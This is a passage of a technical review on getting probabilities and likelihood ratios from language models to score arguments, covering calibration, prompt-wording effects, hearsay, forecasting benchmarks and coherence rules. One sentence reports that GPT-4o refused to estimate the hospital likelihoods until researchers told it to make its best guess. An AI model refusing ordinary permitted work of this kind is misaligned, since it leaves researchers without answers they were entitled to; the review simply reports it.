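*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026) asked models for likelihoods directly, adapting an experiment that Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji had run on people in 2019. A man and a woman work for the same airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. The model estimates the chance that the man is the pilot. It is then told that the man (in half of the sessions, the woman) recently communicated with air traffic control, and estimates the chance again. It also estimates two likelihoods, the percentage of pilots of that person's sex who communicate with air traffic control and the percentage of flight attendants of that sex who do.

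GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each did this 840 times. They nearly always gave 0% for flight attendants, which made the likelihood ratio infinite in 99.0% of GPT-4o's responses and 95.6% of Claude's. Among the 348 people in the original experiment, about 24% of the ratios were infinite. The finite ratios had a median of 9 when the person was a man and 4 when the person was a woman. A version with a doctor, a nurse and surgery produced infinite ratios in 99.3% of GPT-4o's responses, all of Claude's and 34.7% of people's.

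Vitali and Banaji conclude that the models were applying a rule that nurses don't perform surgery, whereas people gave graded estimates. Rounding is another possible explanation, because the question asked for a percentage and a model could round 0.2% to 0. Either way, GPT-4o's other answers don't fit a literal zero. In the hospital version, applying Bayes' rule to GPT-4o's own numbers gave a posterior of exactly 1 in 99.3% of responses, but GPT-4o itself gave a posterior of 1 in only 6.2%. Scoring with those zeros would therefore have greatly overstated the model's certainty.

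Replacing the zeros doesn't recover the missing information, because the size of the score then depends mostly on the value chosen to replace them, as in the drug trial. Asking how many nurses in 100,000 perform surgery might produce a small but usable number, but Vitali and Banaji asked only for percentages.

Both models are several generations old. Newer ones may give fewer zeros, but they still give many extreme answers. Jhang asked four newer models for the probability of everyday statements, and between 14% and 39% of the answers, depending on the model and its settings, were at most 5% or at least 95%. Some of those answers may be right.

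The order of the questions also changed the numbers, because each session was one continuous conversation. In the hospital version, Claude's median prior probability that the man was the doctor was 0.50 when it gave its priors first and 0.71 when it gave its likelihoods first, which raises the prior odds from 1 to 2.4. All 210 of its posteriors were exactly 1 when the likelihoods came first, compared with a median of 0.95 when the priors came first. People's answers also shifted with the order in the hospital version, though less than Claude's. In the airline version, only the models' answers shifted. When the conversation opened with the hospital likelihoods, GPT-4o refused to estimate them until the researchers told it to make its best guess. Putting each question in a separate conversation prevents one answer from influencing the next.

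### Rewording the instructions

Small changes to the instructions seem to matter little. Xia and colleagues tested ten ways of getting a confidence score out of a model, on eleven models with 7 to 123 billion parameters and four sets of factual questions. They kept each question fixed and worded the instructions around it in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They compared the confidence scores wherever the answers meant the same thing. On two of the question sets, the standard deviation across versions averaged 0.01 and 0.02 for stated confidence. For the probability that the model gave the token "True" when judging whether its answer was true, the standard deviation averaged 0.05 and 0.07. Variation of that size matters more when the likelihood is small, such as the 0.2 in the drug trial.

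A readout can also be stable because it fails to change when it should. To check this, Xia and colleagues took the average gap in confidence between two answers to the same question when the answers differed in meaning, and subtracted the average gap when they were equivalent. On the same two question sets, the difference was only 0.03 and 0.07 for stated confidence, compared with 0.18 and 0.25 for the probability of "True". So stated confidence, which was steadier under rewording, was also less responsive to a change in the answer's meaning.

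A confidence score can pass an ordinary calibration test even if it ignores the answer it is supposed to assess. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues built a score that depended only on how hard the question was, and its calibration error was 0.01. For argument scoring, the analogous failure would be a model that gives almost the same likelihood whether the prompt says the hypothesis is true or false. Its answers could be perfectly repeatable, but every likelihood ratio would be close to 1. A stability test should therefore include prompt changes that ought to change the answer as well as ones that ought not to.

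Larger changes to a prompt can have a much larger effect. Karmakar and Chatterjee ran small open models on five tests with five versions of each prompt and 500 examples per combination. In one version, the instruction came before the text instead of next to the point where the model had to answer. On two tests of classifying short texts by topic or sentiment, this lowered accuracy for all five main models, by 6 to 47 percentage points. On two tests of reasoning, the same change moved accuracy by at most about 6 points in either direction. Larger models were not consistently less sensitive to the prompt. On the sentiment test, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst prompts was 8 points for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 50 points for one with 7.2 billion, excluding a version that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

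This part of the audit measured accuracy, so it shows that a prompt can change which answer a small model gives, but not how far its probabilities move. It also shows that scoring software can easily create an apparent wording effect. When the prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, measured accuracy on a science test fell from 80% to 14%. Most of the fall occurred because the scoring rule looked for the chosen letter only at the start of the reply or of its last line. A rule that searched for phrases such as "the correct answer is" recovered 94% of the loss from the same replies. A program that collects likelihoods can fail in the same way, for example by picking up a number from the reasoning instead of the final estimate.

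### The same news from "someone"

Arguments often report evidence at second hand. For example, an article may say that a trial found improvement, or that a doctor said so. Jhang tested whether reporting evidence this way, instead of stating it directly, affects how much a model's probability changes. Jhang selected 240 pairs of situation and hypothesis from δ-SNLI, a dataset that takes its situations from photo captions. For each pair, Jhang used one sentence that people had written to make the hypothesis more likely and one to make it less likely.

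The model gave a probability for the hypothesis from the situation alone. In separate conversations, it gave another after each new sentence, which was introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Jhang tested 15 configurations, each a model with the settings and software used to run it. Two were small models run on a local computer and tested on all 240 pairs, and the other 13 were tested on 120.

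The main measure is the average move in the expected direction. Write p₀ for the probability before the news, and p₊ and p₋ for the probabilities after the strengthening and the weakening sentence. For each pair,

average move = ½[(p₊ − p₀) + (p₀ − p₋)] = ½(p₊ − p₋)

so the prior drops out. With the news stated as fact, all 15 configurations moved in the right direction on average, by 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points. The table gives the seven configurations for which Jhang reported how much the move differed between two runs of the same prompts.

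| Configuration | Pairs | Move when stated | Reduction with "Someone said" | Average difference between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, local | 240 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B, local | 240 | 20.0 | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 120 | 25.3 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| claude-sonnet-5.5 | 120 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| gemini-3.8-flash, low effort | 120 | 26.6 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
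| gemini-3.8-flash, high effort | 120 | 28.3 | 4.1 | 1.4 |

Depending on the configuration, between 5% and 25% of the stated sentences moved the probability in the wrong direction, which the averages do not show. Many of these moves were small enough to be noise, and some of the labels are doubtful. In the dataset's own human check, people judged about 9% of the sentences labelled as weakening to be strengthening.

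Adding "Someone said that" reduced the average move by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 configurations. In the other two, the average move fell by 0.9 points for gpt-oss-120b, which could be chance, and rose by 0.6 points for Qwen3.5-4B.

A smaller move can be correct, because hearsay is weaker evidence. Suppose we hear about the drug trial from someone who reports results correctly 90% of the time. If the drug works, the chance of hearing about improvement is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to about 2.8. A fallible source should move the ratio towards 1, and past it only if the source is wrong more often than right.

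Some models did reverse. In all seven configurations in the table, moves in the wrong direction were more common with the reported version than with the stated one. In one item, two college football players are in a game, and the weakening sentence is that the players are all ten years old. A Gemma model lowered its probability for the hypothesis from 80% to 0% when the prompt stated this as fact, but raised it to 100% when the prompt attributed it to "someone". The claim is absurd for college players, so the model had good reason to dismiss it, but that would have left the probability at 80%. Jhang suggests that "someone said" may imply that the person passing on a claim doesn't quite believe it, or may make a model reason about the conversation instead of the claim.

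For an automatic scorer, "a trial found improvement" and "the author says a trial found improvement" are therefore different pieces of evidence. An extraction step that only sometimes drops the attribution will change the scores for no good reason.

### Why the right size is unknown

Jhang's results can't show whether a move of 16 or 29 points is too small, too large or about right, because the people who wrote the sentences in δ-SNLI recorded only the direction of each one's effect. Asking people for probabilities on the same items, under the same procedure, would show whether models move more or less than people do. Judging whether either moves by the right amount would require items whose likelihoods can be taken from statistics.

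Changes in percentage points also don't translate directly into likelihood ratios. A 20-point rise multiplies the odds by 2.3 if it goes from 50% to 70%, but by 13.8 if it goes from 78% to 98%. A model that already gives 100% can't go any higher. An average change in percentage points is enough to show that a model usually gets the direction right, which is the least demanding use of a score.

### Noise, wording and averages

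Two answers can differ because the wording changed or because the model ran again. To measure the second effect, Jhang repeated 20 of the pairs with identical prompts. Single probabilities differed between the two runs by 9.6 points on average for Qwen3-8B, 7.7 for OLMo-2-7B and 2.3 for gpt-6.1-sol. For Qwen3-8B, "Someone said" changed the average move by 2.0 points, but the move on a single pair typically differed by 5.7 points between runs, so the effect of the wording is visible only in an average over many pairs. If a small model is asked a question once in each of two wordings and answers 20% and 28%, the difference is almost no evidence about the effect of the wording.

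Averaging over paraphrases reduces both kinds of variation. Let σ_w be the standard deviation of the differences between wordings and σ_r that of the noise between runs. The average over K randomly chosen wordings, with n runs of each, has a random error of about

√(σ_w²/K + σ_r²/(Kn))

If the standard deviation is 5 points between wordings (σ_w) and 8 points between runs of the same wording (σ_r), ten runs of a single wording leave an error of 5.6 points. Running each of ten wordings once takes the same number of runs and leaves an error of 3.0 points. The wordings must mean the same thing, though, because averaging the probabilities for a stated fact and a rumour of it would not give a likelihood for either.

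Averaging over wordings, like repeating a question, does not remove an error that all the answers share. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that stated confidence on MMLU-Pro was higher than token probability whether they asked for a decimal or a percentage, and averaging the two wordings would have kept most of the gap.

The result also depends on which quantity one averages across paraphrases. Suppose P(E|H) is 0.8 and two paraphrases give 0.01 and 0.09 for P(E|not H). Averaging the likelihoods gives 0.05, and so a likelihood ratio of 16. Averaging the log likelihood ratios gives a ratio of 27, and averaging the ratios gives 44. If either paraphrase gives zero for P(E|not H), the last two averages are infinite.

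### Asking for five estimates at once

A model asked for a single probability often gives an extreme one, so several researchers have asked for more than one candidate answer, with mixed results. Jhang cites Tian and colleagues (2023), who had GPT-4 list four possible answers with a probability for each. Compared with asking for a single answer, this lowered the calibration error on two sets of questions and raised it on a third.

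Jhang's own version had the model give five estimates of one probability, each with a weight, and used the weighted mean. This made extreme values (at most 5% or at least 95%) less common in all 15 configurations, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. In most configurations, it also made the model's probabilities move less in response to the news. The average move fell from 18.6 to 10.7 points for Qwen3-8B and from 20.0 to 6.3 for OLMo-2-7B. It fell by only 2.5 points for gpt-6.1-sol and didn't clearly change for claude-sonnet-5.5.

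With five estimates instead of one, Qwen3-8B's probabilities moved less, and more of them moved the wrong way. The share of strengthening sentences that left the probability unchanged fell from 23% to 5%, while the share that moved it the wrong way rose from 14% to 34%. Many of the sentences that had no effect with a single estimate moved the probability the wrong way with five.

Part of the loss comes from how the software combines the five numbers. In 14 of the 15 configurations, the estimate with the largest weight moved furthest, followed by the weighted mean and then the plain mean. For gpt-oss-120b, the plain mean moved 5.9 points less than a single estimate, the weighted mean 2.3 points less, and the estimate with the largest weight 1.7 points more. Jhang made this comparison after seeing the main results, so it needs repeating on new data. In a smaller test, two older OpenAI models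 gave five estimates without weights. Leaving out the weights restored much of the lost movement, but the five estimates were also less than half as far apart, which makes the method more like asking for a single estimate.

The distance between the estimates could indicate how unsure the model is. In nine configurations, it shrank after a fact was stated and was larger when the same information was given as a rumour, as one would expect if it reflected real uncertainty. The two local models and four of the others didn't show this pattern, so anyone scoring arguments would have to check for it in each model before using the distance as an error bar.

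A method can make a model's answers less extreme without making them less biased. If the correct likelihoods are 0.9 and 0.05, their ratio is 18, and a method that pulls them to 0.75 and 0.2 reduces it to 3.75. Jhang proposes testing the method on both information that should change an estimate and information that should not, such as an irrelevant number. If using five estimates weakened the effect of both equally, the method would only make the model respond less to everything.

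## Are the probabilities calibrated, and can that be checked for likelihoods?

Anyone can compare a model's probability with the answer to a question once the answer is known. This is often possible for a prior, such as the probability that a drug works, because people usually find out eventually whether it does. It is much harder for P(E|not H), which describes what would have happened if the hypothesis were false.

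### Two measures on ten forecasts

Suppose a model estimates the chance that each of ten drugs works, and four of them do. It gives five drugs a 0.8 chance, and three of those work. It gives the other five a 0.2 chance, and one of those works. The 0.2 estimates match the observed frequency exactly, but the 0.8 estimates are 20 percentage points too high.

The binned calibration error, usually called expected calibration error, groups forecasts with similar probabilities into bins. It is the average gap between the mean forecast and the actual frequency in each bin, weighted by the number of forecasts in the bin. Here it is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each probability and its outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. For a drug given a probability of 0.8, the squared difference is 0.04 if it works and 0.64 if it fails. The average over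 all ten drugs is 0.22.

A second model gives every drug a 0.4 chance. Its calibration error is zero, but it cannot tell a good drug from a bad one, and its Brier score is 0.24. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, use a standard decomposition that explains the difference:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared calibration gap, averaged over the bins. Resolution is the squared difference between each bin's frequency and the overall frequency, also averaged over the bins. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes. The first model's score is 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24, and the second's is 0 − 0 + 0.24.

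If half of all small trials report improvement, a model that answers 0.5 whether or not the drug works is calibrated over all trials but useless for scoring arguments. We therefore have to check likelihoods separately for true and false hypotheses. This check needs far more than ten forecasts, since a forecaster who is right to say 0.8 will see three or fewer successes out of five about a quarter of the time.

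### Questions that later resolve

The best AI forecasting systems now do about as well as superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) found no statistically significant difference between several systems and superforecasters. The p-value for the top system, from Cassi AI, was 0.41, which does not show that the two are equal. The comparison also relies on extrapolation, because superforecasters last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects to this fixed baseline in *Not So Fast* (2026).

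Live tournaments avoid that problem. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots were 20.0 points per question behind. In spring 2026, they were 1.25 points behind on 99 questions, with a 95% interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a latest gap of 0.26 points, again not statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

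These systems typically search the news and combine several forecasts. A scorer that asks one model for a prior will probably get less accurate forecasts. Li et al. gave models 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without search. On questions that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models from that year had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for a constant forecast at the overall rate. Three of the four had training data that ran past June 2025, so they may have seen some of the answers. The fourth, Opus 4.1, scored 0.183. Newer models may do better without search, but a model can get a respectable Brier score while knowing little about the individual question.

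Models with similar accuracy can still differ in calibration. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four leading models made similar predictions and none beat the betting market, but their calibration differed sharply.

### Confidence in answers

Early studies of model confidence had mixed results. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that models carry useful information about what they know. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that chat models' stated confidence could be better calibrated than their token probabilities, but Xiong and colleagues (2024) found persistent overconfidence. Models have since become far more capable, but they are still overconfident on hard problems.

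Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. An audit reduced the list to 87. The model's average stated probability was 62%, but it settled only nine, or 10%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time. The probabilities still helped with ranking, since a settled conjecture had a higher probability than an unsettled one about 71% of the time. Asking for a hundred problems above 50% may have encouraged inflated numbers, and predicting one's own success is a different task from judging evidence. Even so, the result is a reason not to trust the size of a score when the model gets only the order roughly right.

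Small models do worse. The five models that Karmakar and Chatterjee tested stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy on the hard exam questions of MMLU-Pro. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) found that Gemma 3 4B gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions and got 57.2% right. Its stated confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity did so 84% of the time.

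*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in four larger models. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than calibrated token probabilities did, and the models' internal activity held more information than either. So some of the failure comes from how confidence is extracted from the model. More reasoning does not reliably help. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that, on prediction markets, extended deliberation raised confidence without adding evidence and made calibration worse.

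Models can also be underconfident. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) comes closer to argument scoring, because it gave models biomedical evidence about hypotheses with known outcomes. Half of the hypotheses were true, but untrained models tended to give them probabilities that were too low. All the models gave too little weight to evidence from other drugs with the same mechanism, and most gave too much to broad genetic summaries that bore only indirectly on the question. Telling the models to start from a prior of 0.5 improved calibration modestly but made them worse at distinguishing true hypotheses from false ones. If a model overweights one kind of evidence and underweights another, no single correction will fix its scores.

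### Correcting and training the model

The cheapest correction is Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b, to questions that have already resolved:

corrected log odds = a + b × stated log odds

With a = 0 and b = 0.5, for example, a stated 0.9 becomes 0.75. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by Metaculus, reports that the correction improved bots' Brier scores on yes/no questions by 0.016. The correction keeps the forecasts in the same order if b is positive, but it does not make them coherent.

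Training can change the forecasts themselves. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) used reinforcement learning on about 2,100 resolved questions to train a small open model that searches for evidence. On 265 new questions, the model's calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, lower than that of the larger commercial models it was compared with, including Claude Opus 4.5. A proper score, such as the Brier score, gives forecasters their best average result when they report the probability they actually believe. In the biomedical study, training on proper scores improved both calibration and the ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones.

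Training a model to state its confidence can also fail. Cacioli first trained Gemma only on questions where its most common answer was right, so nearly all the training examples had high confidence, and the model learned to write 95% for almost every question. After Cacioli added the other questions, it wrote either 5% or 95% nearly every time. The answers it gave 5% were right 22% of the time, and those it gave 95% were right 77% of the time. If a model gave likelihoods of 0.95 and 0.05 with the same miscalibration, their ratio would be 19, while the measured frequencies give about 3.5.

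### Why a likelihood has no outcome of its own

One trial can't show whether 0.2 was the right value for P(E|not H), the probability of the trial's result if the drug is useless. If the drug works, we can't observe what the trial would have reported for a useless drug. Even if the drug is useless, we have only one outcome, which was known before anyone asked for the probability.

A likelihood can only be checked as a rate over similar cases, and someone has to decide which cases are similar. For example, small trials of useless drugs may report improvement at one rate, those of useless painkillers at another, and those paid for by the manufacturer at a third, and all three rates could be correct.

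A model that is good at ordinary forecasting may still do poorly on conditional questions, and every likelihood is conditional. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier and found that models did significantly worse when a question began with "if". The experts Alexander spoke to thought that models were still behind superforecasters on such questions but expected them to improve gradually.

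### Cases with known answers

Medicine has statistics for some likelihoods. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (2023) asked a language model and 553 clinicians for the probability of disease before and after a test in five cases. The table shows the pneumonia case, with median estimates and the likelihood ratios they imply:

| | Before the test | After a positive result | Implied ratio | After a negative result | Implied ratio |
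|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 25–42% | 46–65% | 2.6 | 10–19% | 0.33 |
| Language model | 72% | 95% | 7.4 | 25% | 0.13 |
| Clinicians | 80% | 95% | 4.8 | 50% | 0.25 |

After a negative result, the model's 25% is much closer to the reference than the clinicians' 50%, but its implied likelihood ratio is further away. The model's prior was too high and its update was too large, so the two errors partly cancelled. Checking only the posterior would have hidden this. This is one case with an old model, and ratios computed from medians are approximate, but the same check would work for any evidence with published error rates.

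Researchers can also check probabilities in artificial cases, where the answer can be known. In one scenario in *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026), the prior probabilities of a rising market, a falling market and a crisis were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Given the evidence, a language model put almost all its token probability on the falling market, while an independent reference calculation favoured the rising one. A correction fitted on other scenarios recovered much of the missing probability. Alexander describes work at the Forecasting Research Institute with *Freeciv*, a strategy game that researchers can replay many times from the same saved position. They could estimate both likelihoods by counting how often the evidence appears in replays where a condition holds and in replays where it doesn't. How well results from a game apply to real evidence is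 unknown.

### Measuring likelihood ratios instead of asking for them

With enough labelled cases, a scorer can estimate likelihood ratios directly and does not need the model's stated likelihoods. Suppose 80 of 100 effective drugs and 20 of 100 useless ones had a small trial that reported improvement. The estimated likelihood ratio is 4, with a 95% range of about 2.7 to 6.0. With a thousand drugs of each kind and the same proportions, the range narrows to about 3.5 to 4.5.

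Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, applies this idea to systems that read many sources about one case. A language model reads each source separately and either names an explanation or reports insufficient evidence, without being asked how confident it is. Wu groups the readings into classes by two observable features, whether the source was long enough to be informative and whether the model gave a reason grounded in it. For each class, Wu uses labelled cases to estimate α, how often a reading names an explanation when that explanation is correct, and β, how often a reading names an explanation when that explanation is incorrect. A reading that names a given explanation adds log(α/β) to its log odds, and a reading that doesn't name it adds log[(1−α)/(1−β)], which is negative.

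In Wu's example, α is 0.9, β is 0.2 and the prior is 0.2. Each source that names the explanation adds 1.50 to its log-odds, and each that doesn't subtracts 2.08. The explanation's probability is about 0.39 if two of three sources name it, and about 0.001 if two of six do. A count of votes would treat the two cases alike. The calculation assumes that the sources are independent given the truth and that a source's silence is evidence against the explanation, so Wu adds a discount for sources with a common origin.

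Estimating the rates with Wu's smoothing also avoids zero probabilities. The smoothing in effect adds one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss, so an explanation that the model never wrongly named in 20 cases gets a false-positive rate of 1/22, or about 0.05. The rate falls further only if the model avoids that error in more cases.

The drawback is that all readings in a class count equally. A careful trial and a sloppy one get the same ratio if their reports are equally long and the model gives a grounded reason for each. Wu has also not tested the formula in practice. The working system uses weights set by hand, and its evaluation covered only 33 cases and did not compare the two ways of combining evidence. The paper makes a good mathematical case for measured rates but offers no experimental evidence that they work better than stated likelihoods.

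A compromise is to keep the model's own likelihood ratios, which can reflect the content of each argument, and correct their logarithms with a formula like that of Platt scaling. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) also uses a model's own likelihoods, comparing how probable a claim's text is under a description of factual statements and under a description of non-factual ones. It analyses when errors common to both likelihoods cancel.

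### A test for likelihood ratios

Forensic scientists have a measure for testing such ratios, because they too have to say how strongly a voice recording or a text points to one person. As *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) recounts, Brümmer and du Preez introduced the log-likelihood-ratio cost in 2006 to evaluate speaker verification. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) gives the formula, in which LR is the likelihood ratio:

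cost = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) where H is true + average of log₂(1 + LR) where H is false]

Zero is perfect. A system that always answers 1, and so treats everything as worthless evidence, has a cost of exactly 1.

Consider ten claims, five true and five false, with one piece of evidence about each. A model gets the direction right for four of the true claims and four of the false ones. It always gives the same strength, so that its ratio is either r or 1/r. Evidence that it counts as support turns up for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so the correct r is 4. The cost depends on the r it uses:

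| r | Cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 0.79 |
| 80 | 1.28 |

For r = 4, each half of the formula averages four penalties of log₂(1.25) = 0.32 and one of log₂(5) = 2.32, which gives 0.72. A model that gives ratios of 80 instead is right about the direction just as often, but it scores worse than it would with no evidence. A single infinite ratio in the wrong direction would make the average penalty infinite.

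The measure can also show how much of the loss comes from miscalibration. *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* (2025) recalculates the measure with perfectly calibrated ratios, which leaves only the loss from failing to tell the cases apart. In the example, the remaining loss is 0.72, and using a ratio of 80 instead of 4 adds 0.56 through miscalibration.

Forensic systems can do very well on this test. A typical run of the best system in *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) scored 0.0225, where lower is better. But when the prior odds were very low, using that run's ratios was worse than ignoring the evidence, and in the worst run the smallest and largest ratios were miscalibrated. Extreme ratios are hard to check because the errors that would reveal miscalibration are rare.

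These checks depend on having the right labelled cases. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) advises using cases that resemble the one at hand as closely as possible. By that standard, good calibration on drug trials is weak evidence that a model's likelihoods are calibrated for a newspaper column on immigration.

### Claims that never resolve

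People argue most about claims that no event will settle, such as whether a war was justified or whether a policy did more good than harm. We can measure calibration only on questions whose answers become known.

There is a reasonable case that calibration on forecasting questions carries over to likelihoods. Forecasting benchmarks cover many subjects, and the Forecasting Research Institute notes that market questions often require judgment about novel, one-off events. The evidence for a contested claim also often raises ordinary questions that have answers. For example, we can ask how often a survey of 400 restaurants would miss a real fall in employment, even if we may never settle whether a minimum wage law did more good than harm. A model that is good at such questions can supply useful likelihoods even if its prior for the whole claim means little.

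The first argument against this is that skill carries over unevenly between subjects, even among questions that do resolve. On the same 34 geopolitical questions, Li and colleagues found a Brier score of 0.102 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.229 for the later Opus 4.6. Geopolitics was Opus 4.1's best category and Opus 4.6's worst. The sample is small, but it suggests that a model's average over all subjects is a poor guide to its skill in any one of them. Prediction markets also leave out questions too vague to settle, so the test excludes many contested claims.

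Some forecasting success may also depend on access to market prices, which nobody publishes for P(E|not H). Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, examined ForecastBench questions that came with a market price. Of the forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 scored worse than the price, and none reliably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. A model can therefore score well by staying close to the price.

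Claims that were once contested and have since been settled would make a closer test, but the answers are often in a model's training data. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study in which models were told to pretend they didn't know an outcome, and it found a 52% gap in Brier score between pretended and real ignorance. The test would therefore need claims settled after a model's training ended, such as claims about a drug's effectiveness that experts disputed until a large trial reported its results. Good calibration on those claims still wouldn't show that a model is calibrated on moral claims or others for which no trial is possible.

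On this evidence, calibration seems more likely to transfer to likelihoods about ordinary events than to priors on contested claims. This is another reason to report the log likelihood ratio and leave the prior to the reader.

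## Do the probabilities obey the rules for negation, conjunction and exhaustive alternatives?

A coherence check works even on claims that never resolve. If a model gives 0.6 to "the war was justified" and 0.6 to "the war was not justified", at least one of the numbers is wrong, whatever the truth about the war. Most tests use one of three rules:

- **Negation:** P(A) + P(not A) = 1.
- **Conjunction:** P(A and B) is no greater than P(A).
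- **Exhaustive alternatives:** if exactly one of several alternatives must be true, their probabilities sum to 1.

The rules also apply to conditional probabilities, so P(E|H) and P(not E|H) must sum to 1. P(E|H) and P(E|not H) don't have to, because they are probabilities of the same evidence under different hypotheses. The drug trial's likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2 happen to sum to 1, but 0.8 and 0.5 would be just as coherent.

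### What a broken rule does to a score

Suppose a model gives 0.3 to "the drug works" and, in a separate conversation, 0.6 to "the drug does not work". These probabilities sum to 0.9 instead of 1. A scorer could use both, which makes the prior odds 0.3/0.6. It could also keep the 0.3 and calculate 0.7 for the negation, or keep the 0.6 and calculate 0.4 for the drug working. After a trial with a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of the drug working, the posterior probability that it works is 0.67, 0.63 or 0.73, respectively. Someone who asks the model only one of the two questions won't detect the inconsistency, but their result will still depend on which one they asked.

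Likelihoods can be inconsistent in the same way. If the model gives a probability of 0.2 that a trial of a useless drug reports improvement and 0.74 that it reports no improvement, the second answer implies 0.26 for improvement. The trial's likelihood ratio is then 4 or 3.1, depending on which answer is used.

A conjunction error can raise an argument's score just because the evidence is described in more detail. Suppose half of all trials that report improvement also report better sleep, whether or not the drug works. Adding "and the patients slept better" to the evidence should then halve both likelihoods, from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.1, and leave the ratio at 4. If the model instead gives the longer description a probability of 0.85 when the drug works, but correctly gives it 0.1 when the drug doesn't, the ratio rises to 8.5.

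Dividing the probabilities of exhaustive alternatives by their total makes them sum to 1, but may not correct the errors in them. Suppose the right probabilities are 0.1 that a drug works well, 0.2 that it works slightly and 0.7 that it does nothing, and a model's answers are each 0.05 too high. They total 1.15, and dividing by that gives 0.13, 0.22 and 0.65. The probability that the drug works well is still 30% too high.

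### The first tests of language models

*Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (Betz and Richardson, 2023) reports on T5 models, an early family of language models, trained on artificial texts. Betz and Richardson elicited the models' degrees of belief and measured how far these violated logic and probability theory. The models were inconsistent at first but gradually became more coherent as they trained on texts they had generated themselves. So a language model can acquire coherence through training, at least in a small artificial setting.

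Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two LLaMA-2 models on ordinary subjects. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather and half about politics and society, such as a random day in England in 2025 being "rainy" and being "cold". For each pair they asked separately about the single events and about combinations with "and", "or" and "not". They then put the answers into identities that must come to zero, for example:

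P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

The equation with two plus terms and two minus terms came out near zero. The other, which has one more plus term than minus terms, came out too high, and equations with two extra plus terms came out higher still. People's judgments show the same pattern. Zhu and Griffiths also asked each question five times. As with people, the answers varied most when their average was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1. The larger models were more coherent and varied less, but none was fully coherent.

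Zhu and Griffiths point out that someone who answered 0.5 to every question would produce the same pattern in the identities. The pattern therefore suggests that the estimates lean towards the middle of the scale.

### The Bayesian Sampler

Zhu and Griffiths explain the lean with the Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgment that Zhu and other colleagues published in 2020. On this account, a person who judges a probability calls N cases to mind and counts how many fit. The person then blends the count with a general prior about probabilities, which acts like β extra cases that fit and β that don't. If the underlying probability is θ, the average estimate is

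(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 10 and β = 1, a probability of 0.3 becomes 0.33 and one of 0.7 becomes 0.67. These still sum to 1 because the first rises by as much as the second falls. Three exhaustive alternatives with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 become 0.25, 0.33 and 0.50, which sum to 1.08.

A model that shrinks its estimates in this way would pass a negation test and still get the scores wrong. The drug trial's likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2 would become 0.75 and 0.25, and the ratio would fall from 4 to 3. Asking about "no improvement" as well would not reveal the error, since 0.75 and 0.25 sum to 1, but asking a question with three possible trial results would.

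The Bayesian Sampler can also produce conjunction errors if people call fewer cases to mind for complicated events. Suppose the probability of A is 0.10 and the probability of "A and B" is 0.08. With ten cases for A and four for the conjunction, the estimate for A is 0.17 and the estimate for the conjunction is 0.22.

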